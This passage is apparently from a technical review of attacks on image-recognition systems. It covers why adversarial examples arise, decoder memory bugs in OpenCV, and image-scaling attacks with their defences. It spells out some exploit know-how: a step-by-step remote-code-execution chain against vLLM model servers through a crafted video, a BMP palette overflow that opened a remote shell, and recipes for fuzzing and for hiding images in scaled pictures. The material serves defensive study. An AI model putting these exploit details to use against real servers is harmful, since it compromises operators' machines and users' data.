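To test whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then used PGD to perturb every training picture until that network gave it the next label in the list of classes, such as "cat" for a bird or "dog" for a deer. The L2 budget was 0.5, so a person would still see a bird. They trained a new network on the altered pictures with their new labels and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. In a second version, they chose the new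 labels at random. They repeated both experiments on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 or 11 per cent. The last row is the most informative, because a network that learned only from visible shapes would have learned to call birds "cat" and would have got almost every test picture wrong. The fresh network must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. So the perturbation that turned a bird into a "cat" contained patterns that real pictures of cats also contain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study,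 concludes that the sensitivity of networks cannot result from overfitting alone. It also reports that people asked to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image did well above chance on most of the images tested, so people may partly perceive these patterns.

The version with random labels is weaker evidence because a perturbation towards "cat" may also strengthen visible cat features very slightly. A network can learn from that trace when the labels are otherwise unrelated to what the pictures show. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy. These traces cannot explain the last row, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong label.

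Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse by removing the fragile features from the training pictures. They used a network that adversarial training had made robust. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted it until the robust network's last layer before the logits gave nearly the same output for both. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures classified 85.4 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 21.9 per cent under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, networks trained on the original pictures, or on pictures adjusted using a non-robust network, got none right. The training pictures therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same, although the adversarially trained network still did far better under attack, at 70.9 per cent.

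If fragile features belong to the data, separately trained networks should pick up many of the same ones, which would explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with shifted labels. Adversarial images from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

### Adversarial images without such patterns

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial images that contain nothing useful. He changed each step of PGD to raise the score of the target class on the network under attack while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, at the correct label. The search thus avoids patterns that the networks share.

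With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD images received the target label from the attacked network in 99.6 per cent of cases and from a newly trained network in 52.1 per cent. For Nakkiran's images, the rates were 98.6 per cent and 0.8 per cent. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7 per cent of the normal test pictures correctly, while one trained on his images managed only 2.5 per cent. The second network gave 75.9 per cent of the pictures the next label in the list, so it had learned from the visible shapes and picked up no more useful features from the perturbations.

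Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a classifier had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones. The pixels had a little noise, and one training label in ten was wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. A ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels. It then failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per value. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Overfitting alone can therefore make a network vulnerable to adversarial images, at least in an artificial task.

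In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that useful features are part of the cause, not that adversarial images cannot be bugs. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as they would expect if shared features cause transfer.

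The two sides largely agree on the facts, and the title "Not Bugs" claims more than the experiments support. Neither side measured how much each cause contributes to a typical network's mistakes. For an attacker who has only a substitute model, the features that networks share matter more, because images that exploit one network's quirks rarely work on another.

### Arguments from geometry

A picture with 150,528 colour values is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, where distances behave differently than in everyday space. Ilyas and colleagues summarise several theoretical papers which prove that, for certain distributions of data, every possible boundary between classes passes close to a large share of the points. No classifier could be robust on such data. Ilyas and colleagues object that reasonably robust classifiers exist for standard picture collections, so this limit cannot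 fully explain what happens in practice.

Tanay and Griffin attribute these mistakes to the boundary that a particular network learns between classes. Real photographs fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, and training only requires the boundary to separate the classes within that region. Outside it, the boundary may tilt and run very close to the photographs. Tanay and Griffin regard this as a form of overfitting, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a new network can learn something true about real pictures from the perturbations.

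Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space a network assigns to each class. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network gave a chosen class a softmax score above 0.9. From many such pictures they calculated the effective number of dimensions in which they vary,

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

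where each λⱼ is the variance in one direction. If all the variation lies in one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in all directions, d is the full number of dimensions. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class had a d of about 10. The pictures that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class had a d of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and most looked like noise to a person.

A class that extends in nearly every direction is close to any picture. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to its surface is about

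(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a typical radius. In their simulation with D = 3,072, it fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072.

They then compared 18 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy, the share of test pictures still classified correctly under attack, had classes with fewer effective dimensions, though even the most robust had a d of about 250. This is a correlation, and the two measurements are not independent. The search starts from noise that varies in every dimension, so a network that needs only a small change to become confident will automatically show a high d. Robust networks are also less confident, typically scoring 60 to 70 per cent on pictures they classify correctly, so a fixed threshold of 90 per cent is stricter for them. The study does not establish what in training produces the vulnerability.

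### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation looks at how a network stores information. Here a feature is something the network represents, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer computes. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The layer's reading for feature j is then

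aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with "ambulance" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "ambulance". The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but it applies to features inside the network instead of pixels.

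In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) noticed that vulnerability rose with superposition in small artificial networks, but they were reluctant to draw conclusions about real ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

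Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in a ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, and found that these reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the argument is weak because it rests mainly on their knowing of no other explanation. More directly, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as ordinary pictures did. Interference would predict this increase, but FGSM images showed almost none there.

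*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In its artificial task, all 1,000 attacks failed on a network with as many dimensions as classes, while networks with fewer dimensions were vulnerable. The task also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5 per cent of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent of one another and each network arranged its features differently, but 98 per cent transferred when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

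They also trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer before the logits. They used the overlaps between classes in that layer to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining eight. When the layer had two dimensions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, but the network classified only 58.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, but the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but researchers first have to identify the features there.

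These explanations are partly compatible. Near-linearity lets small changes add up. Useful but fragile patterns in the data, overlapping features and overfitting can all determine which changes have the most effect. The experiment with shifted labels is the strongest evidence for any one cause, because overfitting alone could not have produced its result.

### No faulty line to patch

A programmer can repair the decoder described earlier by adding a check on the width, and every valid picture will still open. A network that labels a minivan "ambulance" has no faulty line of code to fix. The mistake results from millions of weights that together also produce the correct answers.

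Removing the cause of these mistakes can also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, the robust network classified 90.8 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for the ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not be enough, and that developers also have to control which features a network learns. An operator who learns of an adversarial image can add it to the training data and retrain the network, but this does not remove the vulnerability as correcting a line of code does. The retrained network has different weights, and an attacker can run the same search on it.

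## How can an image file take over the program that reads it?

A malformed image exploits a faulty line of code in the decoder, a kind of flaw that a network does not have. To reserve memory and work out where each byte goes, the decoder uses numbers from the file, such as the width in the earlier example, the height, the number of colours in the palette and the order of the colour channels. Programmers call a write past the end of the reserved memory an out-of-bounds write or a buffer overflow. Most fast decoders are written in C or C++, which do not automatically check whether the data fit.

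### How a wrong number becomes an out-of-bounds write

Xiao and colleagues found a simple bug of this type in OpenCV, a widely used library for image processing. A BMP file may contain a palette, a list of up to 256 colours at four bytes each, and the pixels refer to these colours by number. OpenCV reserved 256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes for the palette but copied as many colours as the file specified. If the file specifies 1,000 colours, OpenCV copies 4,000 bytes, and the last 2,976 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

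A decoder that calculates the size from the header can still get the size wrong. Suppose it stores the result as a 32-bit whole number, which goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then restarts at 0. A picture 32,768 pixels wide and 32,769 pixels high needs 4,295,098,368 bytes at four bytes per pixel. The 32-bit result is 131,072, exactly enough for one row. The decoder reserves space for one row and then starts writing 32,769 of them. This mistake is called an integer overflow, and Xiao and colleagues list one in OpenCV. The OpenCV developers' patch, which they reproduce, limits the width, the height and the number of pixels, and calculates the product as a 64-bit number, which is large enough to hold it.

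A program can also mishandle memory without getting a size wrong, by using a piece of memory after releasing it (use after free) or releasing it twice (double free). By then, the memory may hold something else. OSV's *OpenCV contains a use after free buffer write* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a related mistake in OpenCV 4.10.0 and 4.11.0. The library never sets a variable that should hold an address, so a crafted JPEG may make it write to whatever address the variable happens to contain. Libraries outside machine learning have memory bugs too, such as the 2023 overflow in libwebp, which decodes WebP images.

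### Crash, altered data, redirected program, false label

The effect of a misplaced write depends on where the bytes land. Often the program crashes. The operating system stops a program that writes to memory it does not own, and a program that survives the write may fail later, when it uses the damaged data. Stevens and colleagues point out that somebody then has to restore the system by hand. A file can also stop the program from working without an overflow, by sending the decoder into an endless loop or making it use up all the memory.

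As in the earlier example, the write can also change another value while the program keeps running, or it can redirect the program. Security researchers call it remote code execution (RCE) when an attacker can redirect a program over a network and run commands on the computer.

An attacker can cause a false classification by altering the data that determine the label or by making the program skip the model. A decoder can also pass the wrong pixels to the model without any memory corruption, and then even a perfect model would give the wrong answer.

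Stevens and colleagues went through a typical learning program part by part and listed the bugs that could matter in each one:

| Part of the program | Type of bug | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction, which includes reading the file | missing checks on the input | false labels, spoiled training, wrong clusters, crash, code execution |
| Prediction | numbers too large or too small to store, invalid numbers, lost precision | false labels, spoiled training |
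| Cost function and its minimisation, during training | the same | spoiled training, or training that never ends |
| Storage of the model | lost precision | false labels, spoiled training |
| Clustering, which groups similar inputs | the same as for prediction | wrong clusters |

Some operations, such as taking the square root of a negative number, give an invalid number called NaN ("not a number"). Arithmetic with NaN usually gives NaN again, so a single bad value can spoil a long calculation. A training program that stops only when the loss is low enough will never stop if the loss is always NaN.

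An outside attacker has to go through feature extraction because it is the only part that reads outside data. The rest of the table is mostly reasoning about what could go wrong. Of the seven bugs the group actually found, six were in feature extraction and one was in model storage.

### Searching for wrong answers with a fuzzer

An ordinary fuzzer reports only the inputs that crash a program, so it records nothing if a face detector finds no face and exits normally.

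Stevens and colleagues got around this by turning the wrong answer into a crash, a technique they call steered fuzzing. They used American Fuzzy Lop, a free coverage-based fuzzer, on a sample program for face detection that comes with OpenCV:

1. They started with a photograph of a person's head and shoulders, in which the program found a face.
2. They hid crashes in the decoder. If a file caused a memory error while the program was reading it, the program exited as if nothing had happened. Without this step, the many files that merely crash the decoder would have filled the fuzzer's reports.
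3. After the face detection, they added a branch that crashes the program deliberately if it has found no faces.

In simplified form, the altered program looks like this:

```
pixels = decode(file)            # crashes here are hidden
faces = detect_faces(pixels)
if count(faces) == 0: crash()
```

The fuzzer needs no changes. Every crash it reports now comes from a file that the program processed to the end without finding a face. Code coverage helps guide the fuzzer here, unlike with the digit classifier that Xiao and colleagues tried to fuzz, because a decoder takes different branches for different files.

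After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a JPEG in which OpenCV found no face, although Google Photos showed the person clearly. A bug in OpenCV's own code for displaying pictures made it show only part of certain valid JPEG files. The method produced such a picture in all five trials, so the fuzzer can find this bug reliably, but the result concerns only one bug in one library. A file in which the alterations had destroyed the face would also pass the test, so someone still has to open the results in another program and look.

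This attack has practical advantages over an adversarial image. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because the detector never receives the correct picture. The attacker can also make all 10.1 million attempts on their own copy of OpenCV and then send the target a single file. A decoder bug works on any system that runs the same version of the decoder, whereas an adversarial image made with a substitute model often fails against another network.

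### A filter for bad files, and the developers' response

The search also found 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV. Stevens and colleagues suggested defending against such files by opening each one with PIL, the Python Image Library, and rejecting it if PIL reports an error. Seven of the 3,197 images got through PIL, and six got through the photo service Flickr. Seven is 0.22 per cent of the total, but the paper prints 0.0022 per cent, apparently because somebody added a percentage sign to the fraction 0.0022.

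Either way, the percentage overstates the filter's strength, since an attacker needs only one of the seven. The filter also did not stop the picture with the undetected face, because that file was a valid JPEG. PIL is also a decoder, and it now has to read the attacker's bytes.

Three of the seven bugs received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. CVE-2016-1516 and CVE-2016-1517 cover memory corruption in OpenCV, and CVE-2016-1541 covers a bug in libarchive, a library that unpacks compressed archives. Stevens and colleagues list code execution as a consequence of CVE-2016-1516, but the only effects they describe for OpenCV are crashes and missed faces.

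A bug can also let an attacker damage other users' data. In a demonstration on Malheur, a program that groups malware reports by behaviour, a crafted archive overwrote the stored features of samples that the attacker had not supplied. The demonstration ran with address randomisation switched off. This protection places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so on an ordinary computer the attacker would first have to find the right address.

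The bugs that only led to wrong results received no CVE numbers, and developers marked "many" of them WONTFIX, meaning they did not intend to fix them. Since three of the seven bugs received CVE numbers and another was fixed in Malheur, "many" can hardly mean more than three. Still, the response suggests that the developers regarded a crash as a security problem but did not regard a face silently disappearing as one. Stevens and colleagues also ask who is responsible when the bug is in a library, such as libarchive, which Malheur's developers did not write but whose bugs affect their users.

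### A remote shell from a BMP file

Xiao and colleagues examined three frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and listed 15 flaws with CVE numbers. All 15 are in packages that the frameworks depend on, and 11 are in OpenCV, which both Caffe and Torch used. For 12 of the 15, the only danger listed is denial of service, such as a crash. Two of the 15 are in TensorFlow's dependencies, and the one described in detail involves a crafted sound file, rather than an image, that made a sound classifier hang.

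The palette overflow was much more serious. Xiao and colleagues found that it let them write to any memory address. They used a crafted BMP file to make sample programs, including an image classifier that comes with Caffe, open a remote shell. A remote shell is a command line through which an attacker can control the computer. This is the strongest demonstration in either paper, because a picture was enough to take over the machine that classified it. However, they attacked only sample programs, and they do not say whether address randomisation was on.

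They also describe two routes to a false label, but only as possibilities. One is to overwrite the classification result in memory. At the car park gate this would be difficult, because the decoder runs before the network, and the program would replace anything the file had written to `index` once the network finished. A better target would be data that the program does not recalculate, such as the table of actions. If the file changed the action for class 656, the minivan, to "open", the gate would open for every minivan until the program reloaded the table.

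The other route is to redirect the program so that it skips the model, or runs parts of it in the wrong order, and then uses whatever result is in memory. This is plausible because anyone who can open a shell on the computer can also change what the classifier reports. But neither group used an image to corrupt memory precisely enough to keep the program running normally and make it report a chosen false label.

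Xiao and colleagues write that OpenCV's developers had not confirmed the earlier bugs, but Stevens and colleagues write that the developers had acknowledged three of them by January 2016 and promised to deal with them in future releases.

### How many such bugs are there?

The largest count, now a few years old, is in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) found 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects up to January 2023: 2,154 in TensorFlow, 563 in OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras. They started from official CVE records and also searched the projects' histories for words such as "crash" and "overflow". Two of them then sorted the matches by hand.

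These figures reflect how carefully each project keeps records as well as how many bugs it has. There were only 443 official CVE records, and 407 of them were for TensorFlow, the only one of the five that published its own security advisories. Lai and colleagues found no records for Caffe, although Xiao and colleagues had listed 13 that affected it, because Lai's team searched by framework name and those 13 flaws were in OpenCV and other libraries. An operator who looks up only the framework's name would miss them too. The search for "crash" probably inflated the figures by picking up many faults that no attacker could use.

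Lai and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into seven root causes. Among the causes they gave counts for, the most common was poor control of memory and other resources, with 950 cases. This group includes most of the mistakes described above. Another 418 cases were wrong calculations, such as integer overflows and divisions by zero, and 112 were errors in control flow, often where several parts of a program run at once. The remaining causes were missing protection mechanisms, unhandled special cases, unchecked input and output, and poor coding practice.

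About 42 per cent of the repairs changed fewer than ten lines of code, and another 47 per cent changed between 10 and 99. By this measure, a decoder is far easier to repair than a network that misclassifies adversarial images. But the repair has to reach every program that contains a copy of the decoder, which can take months.

### A video that takes over a model server

Servers for language models now use the same decoders. One example is vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models, including ones that accept pictures and videos, and answers requests over a network. In February 2026, MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the official record of the flaw CVE-2026-22778, disclosed that an attacker could take over a vLLM server. OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) explains how the attack combines two bugs.

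The first bug defeats address randomisation. vLLM opened pictures with PIL, the library that Stevens and colleagues had suggested as a filter. PIL correctly rejected invalid files, but its error message contained the memory address of the object that held the file, and vLLM sent this message back to whoever made the request. According to MITRE's record, the leak reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs from four billion to about eight.

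The second bug is a buffer overflow in the decoder for JPEG2000, a picture format that can also serve for the frames of a video. The frame in this attack has one full-size plane of brightness values and smaller planes of colour values, with half the width and half the height. At one byte per value, a frame of 150 × 64 pixels needs

- 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes for the brightness plane, and
- 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes for a colour plane.

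The decoder uses a field in the file to decide which plane each channel belongs in. If that field swaps brightness and colour, the decoder writes 9,600 bytes of brightness values into the 2,400 bytes reserved for colour, and the remaining 7,200 bytes go into the memory after it. For a frame of width W and height H, the excess is W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H, so the attacker can control its length by choosing the frame size.

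Each piece of memory was the right size for its own plane, but the decoder failed to check whether the data still fitted after the file changed the order. The limits on width and height that OpenCV's developers added after the earlier bugs would not prevent this, because 150 × 64 is a harmless size.

In outline, the whole attack works like this:

1. The attacker sends an invalid picture and reads the address in the error message.
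2. The attacker sends a request with a link to a video, and vLLM downloads it.
3. vLLM passes the video to OpenCV, which decodes it with its own copy of FFmpeg, a widely used library for video.
4. The overflow replaces a stored function address, which the attacker can choose sensibly because of the leak.
5. When the program releases the memory, it calls the function at that address, and the server executes the attacker's command.

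The language model plays no part in any of this.

The flaw affects only servers that run a video model on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. According to OSV's entry, a default installation requires no login, and the attack could work even where the operator had set up an access key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical, at 9.8 out of 10, and lists no suitable workaround, so affected operators have to install the repaired version.

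Red Hat also notes that the attack depends on an older flaw in FFmpeg. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) described this overflow on 9 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM record appeared. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted the next day that a proof of concept existed, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9951 (GCVE-0-2025-9951)* (2025). FFmpeg 8.0 does not have the bug, but OpenCV still contained version 5.1, so updating the computer's own copy of FFmpeg would have left vLLM just as vulnerable.

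Even that update was not always available. Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, repaired release 24.04 but not 22.04, 20.04 or 18.04, because its maintainers considered the necessary changes too intrusive for these older versions (*CVE-2025-9951*, 2025).

There is no public evidence so far that anyone has used the vLLM attack against a real target. CISA recorded no exploitation on 3 February 2026, but that was only one day after publication. Orca Security, which sells security software, also knew of no confirmed cases, but noted that a detailed technical description was already public. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed or unreported.

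### Other image bugs in model servers

Most of the other recent bugs in model servers lead to a crash. NVD's *CVE-2025-15514 Detail* describes one in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. A decoding function returns an empty address when it receives invalid data, and Ollama used this address without checking it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15514*, the model is then unavailable until somebody restarts the service.

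OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models* (2026) describes a crash caused by a valid picture of a single pixel. Some libraries store a picture's dimensions as height, width and number of colours, which gives (1, 1, 3) for this picture. Others put the colours first. vLLM's code misread the order, expected 17 image sections where there were 9, and stopped with an error that shut down the server for everyone. Lai and colleagues attributed about 97 per cent of the vulnerabilities specific to deep learning to missing checks of this kind, on parameters or on properties of arrays such as their size and shape.

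Even normal pictures can make a program fail if it doesn't limit how many it accepts. NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a vLLM flaw that lets an attacker put thousands of JPEG frames into one request. One part of the code allowed 32 frames by default, but the part that handled frames sent directly in the request had no limit, so the server decoded them all and ran out of memory.

| Software | Affected versions | What the attacker sends | Result | Source |
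|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with a video model | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | an invalid picture, then a video with JPEG2000 frames | remote code execution | OSV |
| OpenCV | 4.10.0 and 4.11.0 | a crafted JPEG | possible write to an arbitrary address | OSV |
| vLLM with an Idefics3 model | 0.6.4 to before 0.12.0 | a picture of one pixel | server crash | OSV |
| vLLM | 0.7.0 to before 0.19.0 | thousands of JPEG frames in one request | server crash | NixOS |
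| Ollama | 0.11.5-rc0 to 0.13.5 | data that are not a valid picture | crash of the process that runs the model | NVD |

Another vLLM flaw resembles the bug that hid a face from OpenCV. *CVE-2026-12491* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how vLLM mishandled information about a picture's orientation and transparency. The model could then receive a distorted picture and misinterpret it, without any crash or memory corruption. The flaw received a medium severity score of 4.8 out of 10 and a CVE number, which Stevens and colleagues' bugs of this type had not received a decade earlier.

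## How can the model receive a different picture from the one a person sees?

A person who checks an uploaded picture usually looks at the full-size file, while the network receives a much smaller version that preprocessing makes. An image-scaling attack exploits this difference. The attacker makes an adversarial image by altering a large picture of a sheep so that a person still sees a sheep, but the program gets a clear picture of a wolf when it shrinks the file. The network correctly labels the smaller picture "wolf", so making the network more robust would not stop the attack.

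### One pixel in a hundred

To shrink a picture from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224, the simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each 10 × 10 block and ignores the other 99. It reads 50,176 of about five million pixels. An attacker who replaces only those pixels with another picture controls everything the network receives and leaves 99 per cent of the original unchanged.

Other methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of the pixels in a small window, called the kernel. The bilinear kernel is normally two pixels wide. The bicubic kernel is four pixels wide, so it covers 16 pixels, and those near the centre count most. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a limit on the share r of pixels that the program reads. For a square picture it is

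r ≤ σ² / β²,

where σ is the width of the kernel and β the scaling ratio, here 10. Nearest neighbour reads at most 1 per cent of the pixels, bilinear scaling 4 per cent and bicubic scaling 16 per cent. The attacker can lower the share further by submitting a larger picture.

The weights determine how visible the attack is. Suppose one value in the small picture stands for a block of 100 pixels and has to fall from 200 to 50. If a bilinear kernel is centered exactly between four pixels, each has a weight of a quarter, and the attacker can darken those four by 150 and leave the other 96 alone. If the program instead averages all 100 pixels, the attacker has to darken every one by 150 or turn 75 of them black, which makes the hidden picture easy to see.

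### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let S be the large picture that people should see, T the small picture that the model should receive, and Δ the change to S. The attacker solves

minimise ‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ and 0 ≤ Sᵢ + Δᵢ ≤ 255 for every colour value i.

The tolerance τ says how closely the shrunken picture has to match T. The problem resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack but is much easier, because scaling is linear. Common libraries shrink a picture first horizontally and then vertically, which amounts to

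scale(X) = L · X · R,

where L and R are fixed tables of weights. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced the attack and split the problem into a small one for each column and each row, which standard optimisation software can solve. (Qixue Xiao also led the study of framework bugs described earlier.) If the attacker doesn't know the weights, shrinking a black picture with a white diagonal line reveals them, since each white pixel leaves a trace in proportion to its weight.

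The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the size of the model's input, but nothing else about the model. They also need to control individual pixels. Someone submitting a file through an upload form can do this, but the driver at the car park gate can't set the pixels that the camera records.

### Attacks on frameworks and cloud services

Xiao and colleagues first attacked image classifiers that they had built with Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They hid a 224 × 224 pixel picture of a wolf in a 672 × 224 pixel picture of a sheep, and required every colour value in the shrunken picture to match the wolf picture to within 1 per cent of the full range. The attack worked against the default scaling method of all three frameworks.

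They then tested the image recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which did not disclose their preprocessing. The group considered 100 input sizes, from 201 to 300 pixels, and six combinations of library and method, for a total of 600 settings. Each test picture hid four animals, and each animal appeared under only one setting, so the returned label revealed which setting the service used. This took 150 queries and at most several minutes.

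Once they knew the settings, the researchers hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every photograph. Azure gave the tag "sheep" a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60 per cent of them. When the paper appeared, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed the problem and were working on repairs, and Microsoft was discussing possible solutions.

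The attack has limits. If the program crops or filters the picture before shrinking it, the attacker has to know how it does this and allow for it. A dark picture is also hard to hide in a white one, because people notice the dots.

Web browsers also scale pictures, so two people can see different things in the same file. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a fraudster could send a scanned contract that reads differently on different screens. Scaling can also hide tampering with training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes changes to training pictures that appear only after shrinking, so someone checking the full-size files will miss them.

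### Why some libraries resist

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries to find out how wide their kernels are. The table applies their findings to a scaling ratio of 10. Each percentage is the largest share of pixels that the method can read.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 pixel wide, 1% | 1 pixel wide, 1% | 1 pixel wide, 1% |
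| Bilinear | 2 pixels wide, 4% | 2 pixels wide, 4% | 20 pixels wide, 100% |
| Bicubic | 4 pixels wide, 16% | 4 pixels wide, 16% | 40 pixels wide, 100% |
| Area | 10 pixels wide, 100% | 10 pixels wide, 100% | 10 pixels wide, 100% |

Pillow, an offshoot of the Python Imaging Library (PIL), widens its bilinear and bicubic kernels as the scaling ratio grows. Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a block equally, also widens its kernel this way in every library. These descriptions apply to old versions, so an operator should check the installed version.

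Quiring and colleagues then attacked the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling methods of each library, using 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures and the classifier VGG19. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's top five guesses for the shrunken picture and for the hidden one shared at least one class, which is a lenient test. By this measure the attack always worked, except against Pillow's bilinear scaling, where it worked 87 per cent of the time.

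A successful attack also has to escape notice, so the group asked 36 people what they saw in the full-size pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks went unnoticed at scaling ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, people always spotted the hidden picture. When the attack on Pillow changed fewer pixels, it fooled the classifier in none of 120 bilinear cases and only one of 120 bicubic cases.

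Area scaling was also an effective defence. The researchers designed two new attacks against it, and both gave the classifier the intended picture every time, but the picture they were meant to hide was always visible. One of the attacks usually had to change about half the pixels. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that turning on antialiasing, which smooths a picture before sampling it, eliminated the attacks it studied and reduced performance by a couple of per cent.

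Averaging leaves faint traces of the attack in the small picture, and these can still cause a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling method reads with the median of its neighbours. This filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6 per cent of the attack pictures. A faster filter, which picks a neighbour at random, restored it for 88 to 98 per cent.

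### Hiding a perturbation instead of a picture

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, found a way around the median filter. They hid a small perturbation in the pixels that scaling uses, instead of the whole new picture that earlier attacks had hidden. An attacker has to change many pixels to move a median a long way, but may need to change only a few to move it slightly, because few of the neighbours then have values between the old median and the new one.

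The group adapted the HopSkipJump attack to search for perturbations that are small in the full-size picture but have a large effect after shrinking. They tested it on ImageNet pictures with a scaling ratio of 3, allowing 10,000 queries and the same limit on perturbation size in each test, adjusted for picture size. The ordinary attack on the network alone succeeded for 33 per cent of the pictures. Exploiting an unprotected scaling step raised this to 74 per cent, compared with 39 per cent when the median filter protected that step.

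Gao and colleagues conclude that four of the five defences they tested fail, namely the median filter and three detectors. This is somewhat harsh on the median filter, which removed most of the advantage that scaling had given the attacker. The fifth defence, the random filter, withstood their attacks. On average it gives every pixel in a window the same weight, as area scaling does, so the attacker has no especially influential pixels to exploit.

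They also attacked Tencent's service, spending $1.18 on 3,000 queries for each picture. Exploiting the scaling step raised the success rate from 22 to 52 per cent, which suggests that the repairs Tencent had begun by 2019 had not made scaling safe.

Detection has since improved, according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023). The paper reports that its methods reliably detect attacks that alter the entire shrunken picture, even if the attacker knows about the detector, and also perform well when an attack changes only small parts of it.

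### Hidden instructions in Gemini CLI

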